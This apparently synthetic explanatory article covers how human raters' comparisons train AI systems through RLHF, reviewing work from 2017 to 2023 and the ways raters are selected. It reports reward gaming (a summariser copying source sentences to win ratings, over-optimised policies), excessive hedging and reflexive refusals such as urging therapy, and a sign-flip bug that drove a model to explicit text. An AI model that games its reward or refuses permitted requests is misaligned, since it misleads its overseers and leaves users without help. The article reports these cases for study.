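# Human Raters in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

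## How human ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Human raters compare answers that a model has written and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices by scoring answers, and developers then train the first model to write answers that score well. They use RLHF mostly on chatbots and other language models, often alongside feedback from other AI models and automatic checks. Developers usually pay the raters, whom research papers also call labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or data workers.

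### What a model does before anyone rates it

RLHF starts from a foundation model, a large model that developers have trained on broad data and can adapt to many uses. A language model is trained on text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A model that does this well has learned a lot of grammar and many facts, but predicting text is a different task from answering a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes an example of the difference. The researchers asked the foundation model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories. They chose this prompt to illustrate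 the problem, but the output is a plausible continuation, because one writing exercise often follows another on a web page.

A model trained to imitate text from the web also learns to imitate its mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

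Video games have a score that a model can be trained to maximise, but most tasks have no such formula for success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early experiment with simulated robots and Atari games, gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, for which success would be hard to define from sensor readings alone. A simple formula that roughly fits the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. The quality of text is also hard to capture in a formula. Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of their overlap with a summary that a person wrote, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) notes that critics have found it tracks human judgement poorly.

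People can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, treats this as one of the main reasons the method works.

### Example answers, then comparisons

In the standard method, raters first write answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the foundation model to imitate those answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 13,000 prompts, and the raters had also written most of them. The resulting model answers requests instead of continuing their text.

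Training a model to imitate human-written examples has limits. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this method treats an invented fact and a poorly chosen synonym alike, as departures from the human text, and that the model learns to copy weak examples along with strong ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that good examples are slow and expensive to produce, and that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct answer.

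So in the second step, raters compare answers that models have written. Liu and colleagues give a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

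If this pair had appeared in the interface that OpenAI's raters used for InstructGPT, the rater would have seen the prompt beside one answer at a time and scored each answer from 1 to 7. The rater would also have answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. On a second page, the rater would have ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. In practice, OpenAI showed four to nine answers per prompt rather than two to collect comparisons faster, because ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36.

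Very little of the raters' judgment reaches the reward model. OpenAI trained its reward model only on the order in which raters ranked the answers, and dropped ties. Anthropic's early interface let raters record on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, but Lambert writes that the developers reduced the result to a binary signal. For the South African comparison, the data records only that the Ramaphosa answer beat the Zuma answer for this prompt. It doesn't show whether the rater preferred it for the correct name, the full sentences, or the caution at the end. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

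### From choices to scores

The reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward r. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with a layer that produces a single score. Since the training data consists of choices and not of such scores, the method needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

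P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer's predicted chance rises to 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

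The reward model predicts which of two answers raters will prefer from the difference between the answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scale so that the raters' own example answers averaged zero.

To train the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. For one comparison the training loss, the quantity to be made small, is

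loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Some invented scores show how it works on the South African pair. Say the untrained reward model gives the Zuma answer 0.5 and the Ramaphosa answer −0.5. The gap runs the wrong way, the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the second score and lowers the first. Had the gap been 1 in the right direction, the loss would have been 0.31 and the correction much smaller, because the size of the push is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the losing answer (73% in the first case, 27% in the second).

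The same parameters also score answers to every other prompt, so one comparison about South Africa slightly changes the scores of answers about Brazil. This lets the reward model score answers that no rater has seen. But a comparison can also change the wrong parameters, such as ones that respond to a cautious closing sentence rather than to a correct name. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out, compared with 50% for guessing.

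### From scores to a changed model

The third step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and it turns a prompt into a probability distribution over answers. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small.

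Raters take no part in the reinforcement learning stage. InstructGPT's policies generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored every answer. Christiano and colleagues had built a reward model for the same purpose because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to judge all of it would cost too much.

But the reward model is only an estimate of what raters would choose, and it is most reliable on answers like those they compared. A policy that pursues the score without restraint may end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. The policy trains to maximise the average of

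r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy now gives to that answer, and π_start(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so this cost has the name KL penalty. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that price, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.05 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two jobs. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

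If training worked perfectly, the result would have a simple form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the products by a constant makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. If the starting model gives the Zuma answer twice as often as the Ramaphosa answer, and the reward model now scores the Ramaphosa answer 1 point higher, then how often the trained model gives each answer depends heavily on β.

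| β | exp(1/β), the factor in favour of Ramaphosa | Ramaphosa answers per Zuma answer (0.5 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11,013 |

β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. When β is high, the ratings hardly change the model; when it is low, the policy follows the scores closely, and even a slight, accidental bias in the ratings can become a strong tendency in the model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula differently, treating the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as new evidence, with β setting how much the evidence counts. Because the formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, an answer that starts with zero probability keeps it, so in the ideal case RLHF reweights what the model could already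 write.

Real training only approximates this ideal. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds by about 5 × 10²¹, so the formula is a better guide to the direction in which training shifts the model than to how far a given run will shift it.

The cycle can then repeat, with raters comparing answers from the new policy and developers fitting a new reward model and training the policy again. Judgements of outputs from the current model, or a closely related one, are called on-policy data. Lambert reports that practitioners generally consider such data the best kind, though they have published little to document this.

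Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It inverts the formula that gives the ideal policy from the rewards, so that the rewards can be calculated from the policy. The score of an answer is then β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that applies directly to the policy. One update on the South African pair makes the Ramaphosa answer more likely and the Zuma answer less likely, and the change is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the two in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO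 is simpler to run, but the ratings have to meet the same requirements because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it still relies on a single score per answer and on the Bradley-Terry link.

### What the method takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out the assumptions about raters that this procedure contains:

1. Each rater has a preference about the answers.
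2. The rating task captures that preference.
3. When raters disagree, combining their judgements recovers the true signal.

The term r introduces the first assumption, which is that every choice is evidence of an underlying preference. This is reasonable for the South African question, because one name is right and a rater who knows it will choose the same way next week. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumption also holds for many rating tasks with clear differences in quality, but they are much less confident about judgements of political neutrality, emotional support or harm. Survey researchers have known since a 1964 study by Philip Converse that people will answer questions on which they have no stable opinion, and a rater without an opinion still has to submit an answer. Unless the rater marks a tie, the training loss treats that choice like any other.

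A rater can also hold firm views that the task fails to capture. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could answer consistently, so asking the same question twice would not expose the problem. Raters also make mistakes, but the Bradley-Terry formula treats these as very rare when the gap between two answers' scores is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues thought this too optimistic and assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, however obvious the choice. InstructGPT's loss did not include this adjustment.

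The third assumption, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is that all raters share one preference mechanism. The formula has no term for who the rater is. If 60% of choices favour answer A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 0.4, whether every rater is wavering or two groups hold opposite and settled views. For InstructGPT, only one rater judged most of the comparisons, to save money, so the reward model combined different people's judgments by fitting one set of scores to their choices on different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average rater is always the right target. They suggested that for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might want to give more weight to raters from that group, which the standard loss does not do.

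## How human ratings became central, 2017 to 2023

The method of fitting a reward model to human comparisons and then training against it took its modern form in 2017. Over the next six years, the algorithm changed fairly little, but the raters' work changed much more. In 2017, a contractor chose between two-second clips of a simulated robot. By 2023, a rater held a conversation with a chatbot and chose between its replies. Most of the projects in between had problems with their ratings that later projects tried to fix.

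### Robots and video games

Earlier experiments in learning from people's ratings had used fairly simple tasks, and some of the methods learned only while a person was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues wanted a few hours of a non-expert's time to be enough for useful training.

The researchers gave contractors one or two sentences about each task and showed them pairs of video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. Contractors could choose a clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Each judgement took 3 to 5 seconds on average. With very short clips, people needed a while to work out what was happening. With longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which judging time was still proportional to length.

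For the simulated robots, training on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the task's real score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, or about 5 hours of work. At the US minimum wage, that labour would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing. The Atari results were more mixed. In Q*bert, the model never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

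The researchers also tried a simulated rater, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher real score. On most Atari games, training on the contractors' ratings worked about as well as training on the program's, or slightly worse. The researchers suspected that the worse results came from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that bunched the labels into a few stretches of the game. But in the driving game Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped a model that rarely overtook by chance. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

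The method also worked on tasks that had no score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which in this case the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

When the simulated rater made all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues had shown that a non-expert with two sentences of instructions could be a good enough rater, but they concluded that people need to keep rating while the model trains.

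Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed two remaining weaknesses of learning from comparisons. Each comparison carries little information, so a rater supplies only a few hundred bits an hour, and a model that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing. They supplemented the comparisons with recordings of a person playing. Across nine Atari games, the recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance, although most of the comparisons came from a simulated rater. In Montezuma's Revenge, which demands a lot of exploration, comparisons alone produced no progress. But the recordings made results worse in Enduro, where the human expert had played rather badly.

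### The model that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to language by training a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages raters for AI developers), handled the rating. Raters saw a passage with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best, so the time spent reading each passage went toward judging more options.

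Style was easy to teach. Raters chose the most positive and happy continuation of a book excerpt in one task, and the most vividly descriptive continuation in another. They preferred text from models trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's text 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did about equally well.

Summarization was harder. The researchers used Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with up to 60,000 labels for each source. Following the lesson from Pong, they collected ratings of the policy's recent outputs while it trained, and they retrained the reward model 19 times. For each comparison in the table, they then had three raters judge the summaries of each of 1,024 test texts. The table gives the share of texts on which the majority chose the summary named first.

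| Match-up | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model against human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text against human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Trained model against first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues found the result worrying, because a model of this size should not have beaten people so easily. They found that the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. It had some skill in choosing what to copy. Overall, 28.3% of its Reddit summaries began with the post's first three words, but this fell to 0.2% for posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". Still, raters slightly preferred the output of a trivial program that printed the source's first three sentences to the model's summaries.

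This was partly because the instructions required raters to mark down a summary that included information missing from the text, and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained to imitate human summaries did so in only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. A rater who followed the instructions carefully would therefore often have chosen the copy.

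Ziegler and colleagues did not think this could explain why the copies also beat human-written summaries, which they blamed on the quality of the rating. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, while judging whether a summary covers the important points takes careful reading, so raters who mainly looked for copying could get through more work. The reward model would then have learned to favor copying. The researchers inferred this from the results and did not observe raters at work. The design may also have put the human summaries at a disadvantage, because the researchers cut each text off at 500 tokens. A summary of a full news article could therefore contain true facts missing from the part shown to raters.

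Continuous collection made bad rating difficult to catch. Scale mixed in test items on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the test items came from the original model, so they began to look different from the real items as training changed how the policy wrote. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's judgements might already have shaped the reward model. Any bug in the collection, the reward model or the policy training also broke the whole run.

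The final evaluation could not reveal the copying either, because it used the same vendor's raters and the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues called this practice perilous. A high score under these conditions means that training has produced summaries the raters like, even if they like them because of a bad habit they share. The researchers found the copying only by reading the summaries themselves.

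The researchers proposed collecting ratings in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains between batches. The ratings still follow the policy as it changes, which the Pong result showed was necessary, but researchers have time to check each batch before using it. Continuous collection appeared to help with summaries. Raters preferred the resulting model to one trained only on ratings of the original model's outputs for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The researchers expected batches to keep most of this benefit.

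### The flipped sign

A well-known accident occurred in the same project's task about happy continuations. Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it, even if its tone was positive. A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards the text that raters were predicted to like least.

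A flipped reward would usually have led to gibberish, which someone would soon recognise as a bug. But the same error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was that the penalty still held the model close to natural language. In the notation used earlier, the policy was in effect maximising

−r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Training therefore pushed the model toward fluent text with the lowest possible rating. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, no matter how innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it after the run had finished.

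The raters had done nothing wrong. Their judgements showed which outputs were worst as clearly as which were best, so a single error in the code was enough to train the model towards the worst. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater halt training, as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line. This requires raters to see outputs during a run. Under batched collection they see nothing until the run is over, so developers who collect in batches need another way to watch for such failures.

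### Batches and close contact with raters

Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped heavily with the 2019 team, returned to Reddit summaries to improve the ratings. They switched entirely to collecting ratings in large batches and stopped leaving quality control to a vendor, although vendors still supplied some raters.

The researchers wanted to produce summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgement, and they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They first made many comparisons and discussed disagreements with a few early raters, then wrote instructions for the larger group. New raters went through paid training, in which they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, they could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and they occasionally discussed disagreements on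 video calls. In the end, raters agreed with researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

The project released 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the smaller model's advantage came from its summaries being longer. The models also summarised news articles well after training only on Reddit posts.

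The new ratings offer a partial test of the 2019 diagnosis. On Reddit posts, raters now gave low marks to simple copied extracts, as one would expect if many of the earlier raters had been taking a shortcut. But Stiennon and colleagues had also removed the shortest human summaries, which they found were usually poor, so the copies were now compared with better summaries. On news articles, the carefully trained raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these judgements. Some of the 2019 ratings that looked careless may therefore have been fair judgements of weak human summaries.

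It is also impossible to say how much of the improvement came from better handling of raters, because Stiennon and colleagues used larger models than the 2019 project and changed the algorithm, and no experiment changed only the treatment of raters. The ratings took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers' time, so the team could not also collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries as a baseline. The result therefore does not establish that comparisons were a better use of the money than better examples would have been.

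Even with careful ratings, training too hard against a reward model can raise its score while real quality falls, a problem called over-optimisation. Using an earlier reward model, the researchers trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with human ones. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's predicted quality kept rising. With the weakest penalties, higher scores went with worse summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons improved the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size improved it by about 1.8.

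### From one task to any request

A summary has a fairly clear purpose, but people ask a chatbot for almost anything. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank answers to some 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, and others involved open questions, brainstorming or conversation.

The main result gave companies a strong commercial reason to collect human ratings. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

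The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have favoured InstructGPT. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. But all the judgments came from hired raters, who had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer wanted.

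Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in human feedback was more cost-effective than building larger models for their customers' tasks.

Taking prompts from real use also mattered. For comparison, the team trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large existing public collections of language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections favoured tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, but these were only a small part of what customers wanted.

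The wider range of requests made the raters' job less well defined. At first the researchers asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it made raters speculate about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility about what one can know, which may also have made InstructGPT hedge more than they intended. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the ball's weight. The researchers suspected that raters had rewarded hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to do the same, though they did not test this.

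When a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers wrote that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not with human values in any broader sense.

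### Helpful and harmless

Anthropic, an AI company whose founders included former OpenAI researchers, addressed this conflict by collecting separate ratings for the two goals. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters chatted with models of 52 billion parameters. At every turn the rater saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation with it. In the helpfulness task, raters asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful reply.

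The data came in three parts:

- 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons of replies from the initial model
- 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, for which an early reward model had picked the best of several replies, usually 16, before raters saw them
- 22,000 helpfulness comparisons of replies from models already trained with RLHF

Bai and colleagues managed their raters much less closely than Stiennon and colleagues had. They let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and judged them mainly by spot-checking the quality of their writing. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one that researchers had carefully checked. Their raters agreed with researchers less often than raters in the OpenAI projects did, but raters still clearly preferred the models trained on these ratings to the starting model. The tasks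 and models also differed, so these results don't show which way of managing raters is better.

The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, a detailed plan is the more helpful reply and also the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on comparisons for one goal did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to handle both, and larger ones did so more easily.

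The policies had more trouble, and earlier in the project many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to the question they had asked raters. To score well on a harmful request, a model only had to recognise it and refuse, which is easier to learn than being useful. Raters also chose the worse reply each time, so the conversations got steadily worse. After the first turn, the data therefore held few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to change the person's mind.

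The researchers partly corrected the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They advised others to have raters choose the better reply. But in early versions of the task, some raters had found this confusing and made mistakes, because they were trying to provoke harmful answers while picking the least harmful one.

Anthropic also collected comparisons in batches, retraining its reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. It gave the new policies to raters to get comparisons between good answers, where the existing reward models were least reliable. These comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons from the initial model and 67% of those from the RLHF models.

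To check that the newer data was better and not just more plentiful, Bai and colleagues trained two helpfulness policies with the same settings. One used 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other used 44,000 drawn evenly from all three parts of the data. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence for refreshing the data as the model improves, but the group of raters also changed during the project and its quality probably rose, so the later comparisons may have been better partly because better raters made them.

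### ChatGPT and Llama 2

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had trained the chatbot with RLHF, using much the same method as for InstructGPT, but published no paper on the number of raters or comparisons. Meta published far more about its own chatbot in *Llama 2* (2023). The company had collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 2,000 times as many as Christiano and colleagues had used for each simulated robot. The conversations in Meta's data were longer, on average, than those in earlier public datasets.

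Meta put more effort into comparisons than it had first planned. It began by paying people to write example answers, and found that a few thousand good ones were more useful than millions from outside datasets. It stopped after collecting 27,540 examples. Its researchers had compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. They decided that people's time was better spent comparing answers than writing more.

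Each of Meta's raters wrote a prompt, saw replies from two versions of the model, and chose one. The rater also recorded whether the chosen reply was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta used the strength of the preference in training. It changed the training loss so that the reward model had to score the two replies further apart when the rater saw a large difference. This made the reward model for helpfulness somewhat more accurate.

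Meta also gave raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a separate reward model for each. It left out of the safety data any pair in which the rater had chosen an unsafe reply over a safe one, to avoid teaching the model to prefer harm. The separation mattered most for pairs in which raters saw a large difference between the replies. On such pairs in the helpfulness data, the helpfulness model predicted the rater's choice 81% of the time, compared with 65% for the safety model.

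*Llama 2* describes how Meta's researchers collected human ratings in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chatbot. They considered it important to collect fresh comparisons from the latest model before each new round of training. Until the fourth version, they generated several answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the chatbot to imitate it. In later training, they added PPO on top of this method.

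The reward models were still becoming more accurate as the data grew, and Meta took this as a sign that more ratings would help. While collecting the written examples, its researchers had also found that the choice of vendor or platform could markedly affect the quality of the resulting model, and they recommended checking the data even when a vendor supplies it.

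## Choosing the raters

Meta found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect its model. But a developer who wants better raters first has to decide what the raters are for, because that determines what makes a rater good. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have and observes that developers rarely say which one they have in mind.

### Three roles

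Suppose a developer asks raters whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In the role that Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the developer's staff, who have views about harm but no time to judge tens of thousands of answers. A good rater judges as the staff would have, and staff who review an item and disagree can overrule the rater. The developer should therefore hire people who tend to agree with its staff and drop those who diverge too much.

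In the evidence role, raters know something the developer doesn't. A doctor can tell whether an answer recommends a dangerous dose, and members of a community can show what that community finds offensive. The developer needs experts for questions of fact, and for a community's opinions it needs either a sample that resembles the community or a few people who are unusually good at judging its views. If the developer dropped raters because they disagreed with its staff, it would lose the information it is paying for.

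In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are, and their answers don't have to be correct. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A single rater doesn't have this authority. The group must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must treat its decisions as more than advice.

| Role | Whom to choose | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|
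| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' judgements | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people sensitive to the community's views | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? |

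The election example is less obviously a matter of authority than the others, because there is a fact about who won. Coyne assigns it to authority because deciding whether to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy, which knowing the result doesn't settle.

One group of raters can rarely fill several roles. If a developer picks people for agreeing with its staff, they can't also represent the public, because the selection has removed their independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the staff want to follow an outside standard, such as what doctors consider safe. In that case, doctors are the right people to extend the staff's wishes. Coyne therefore recommends separate raters and procedures for separate qualities. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, though a single reward score already includes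 such a decision.

The choice also affects who is responsible for what the model does. A company that treats raters as its agents keeps full responsibility. Coyne warns that a company that presents its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public, while steering them towards its own views, appears to have handed over a responsibility that it still holds. These are philosophical arguments, and Coyne leaves open how many of RLHF's known faults come from confusing the roles.

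### OpenAI's screening test

OpenAI chose its raters for InstructGPT mainly as extensions of its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues found their 40 or so contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Some customers' prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted people who would notice harmful content and be alert to the preferences of different groups. They assessed candidates in four ways:

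1. Candidates flagged text that could cause strong negative feelings, for example because it was toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had labelled the same text and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to a prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced response, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
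4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. The ranking cutoff was demanding, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time when judging summaries. But the cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results.

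OpenAI's researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive content across many groups, but they could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so they used the self-assessment instead. Coyne counts this question as a minor inconsistency, because it treats raters as a source of evidence in a process otherwise built around agreement with staff. It arguably fits Coyne's exception, though, since the researchers wanted to catch speech that would offend groups other than their own.

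It's unclear how much the screening improved the ratings. The raters who supplied no training data came from the same vendors but had taken no screening test. They liked InstructGPT about as much as the screened raters did, and agreed with one another slightly more. The test may therefore have made little difference for ordinary requests. Its main purpose was to find people who could handle sensitive material, but sexual, violent or denigrating text was too rare in the customers' prompts for the evaluation to show whether the test had found them.

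### Anthropic's writing test

Because Anthropic let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, it did not select them for agreement with its staff. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its replies. Anthropic could also check their writing easily by reading a few conversations.

The researchers began with US workers who held the "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They also tried the site's general and international workers. Spot checks suggested that this data was considerably worse, but they made no systematic comparison. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers assessed only these workers, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept the best for the rest of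 the project. They added people from Upwork after similarly light vetting. This left them with about 30 "select" raters, roughly half from each site, who received the most important tasks. A larger group of MTurk workers mainly did red-teaming.

The select group had about as many Upwork workers as MTurk workers, but the MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of its comparisons in a given week. This was partly because they took on more tasks and were paid per task, which encouraged them to work quickly. Anthropic could pay Upwork workers by the hour, which made it easier to reward very careful work.

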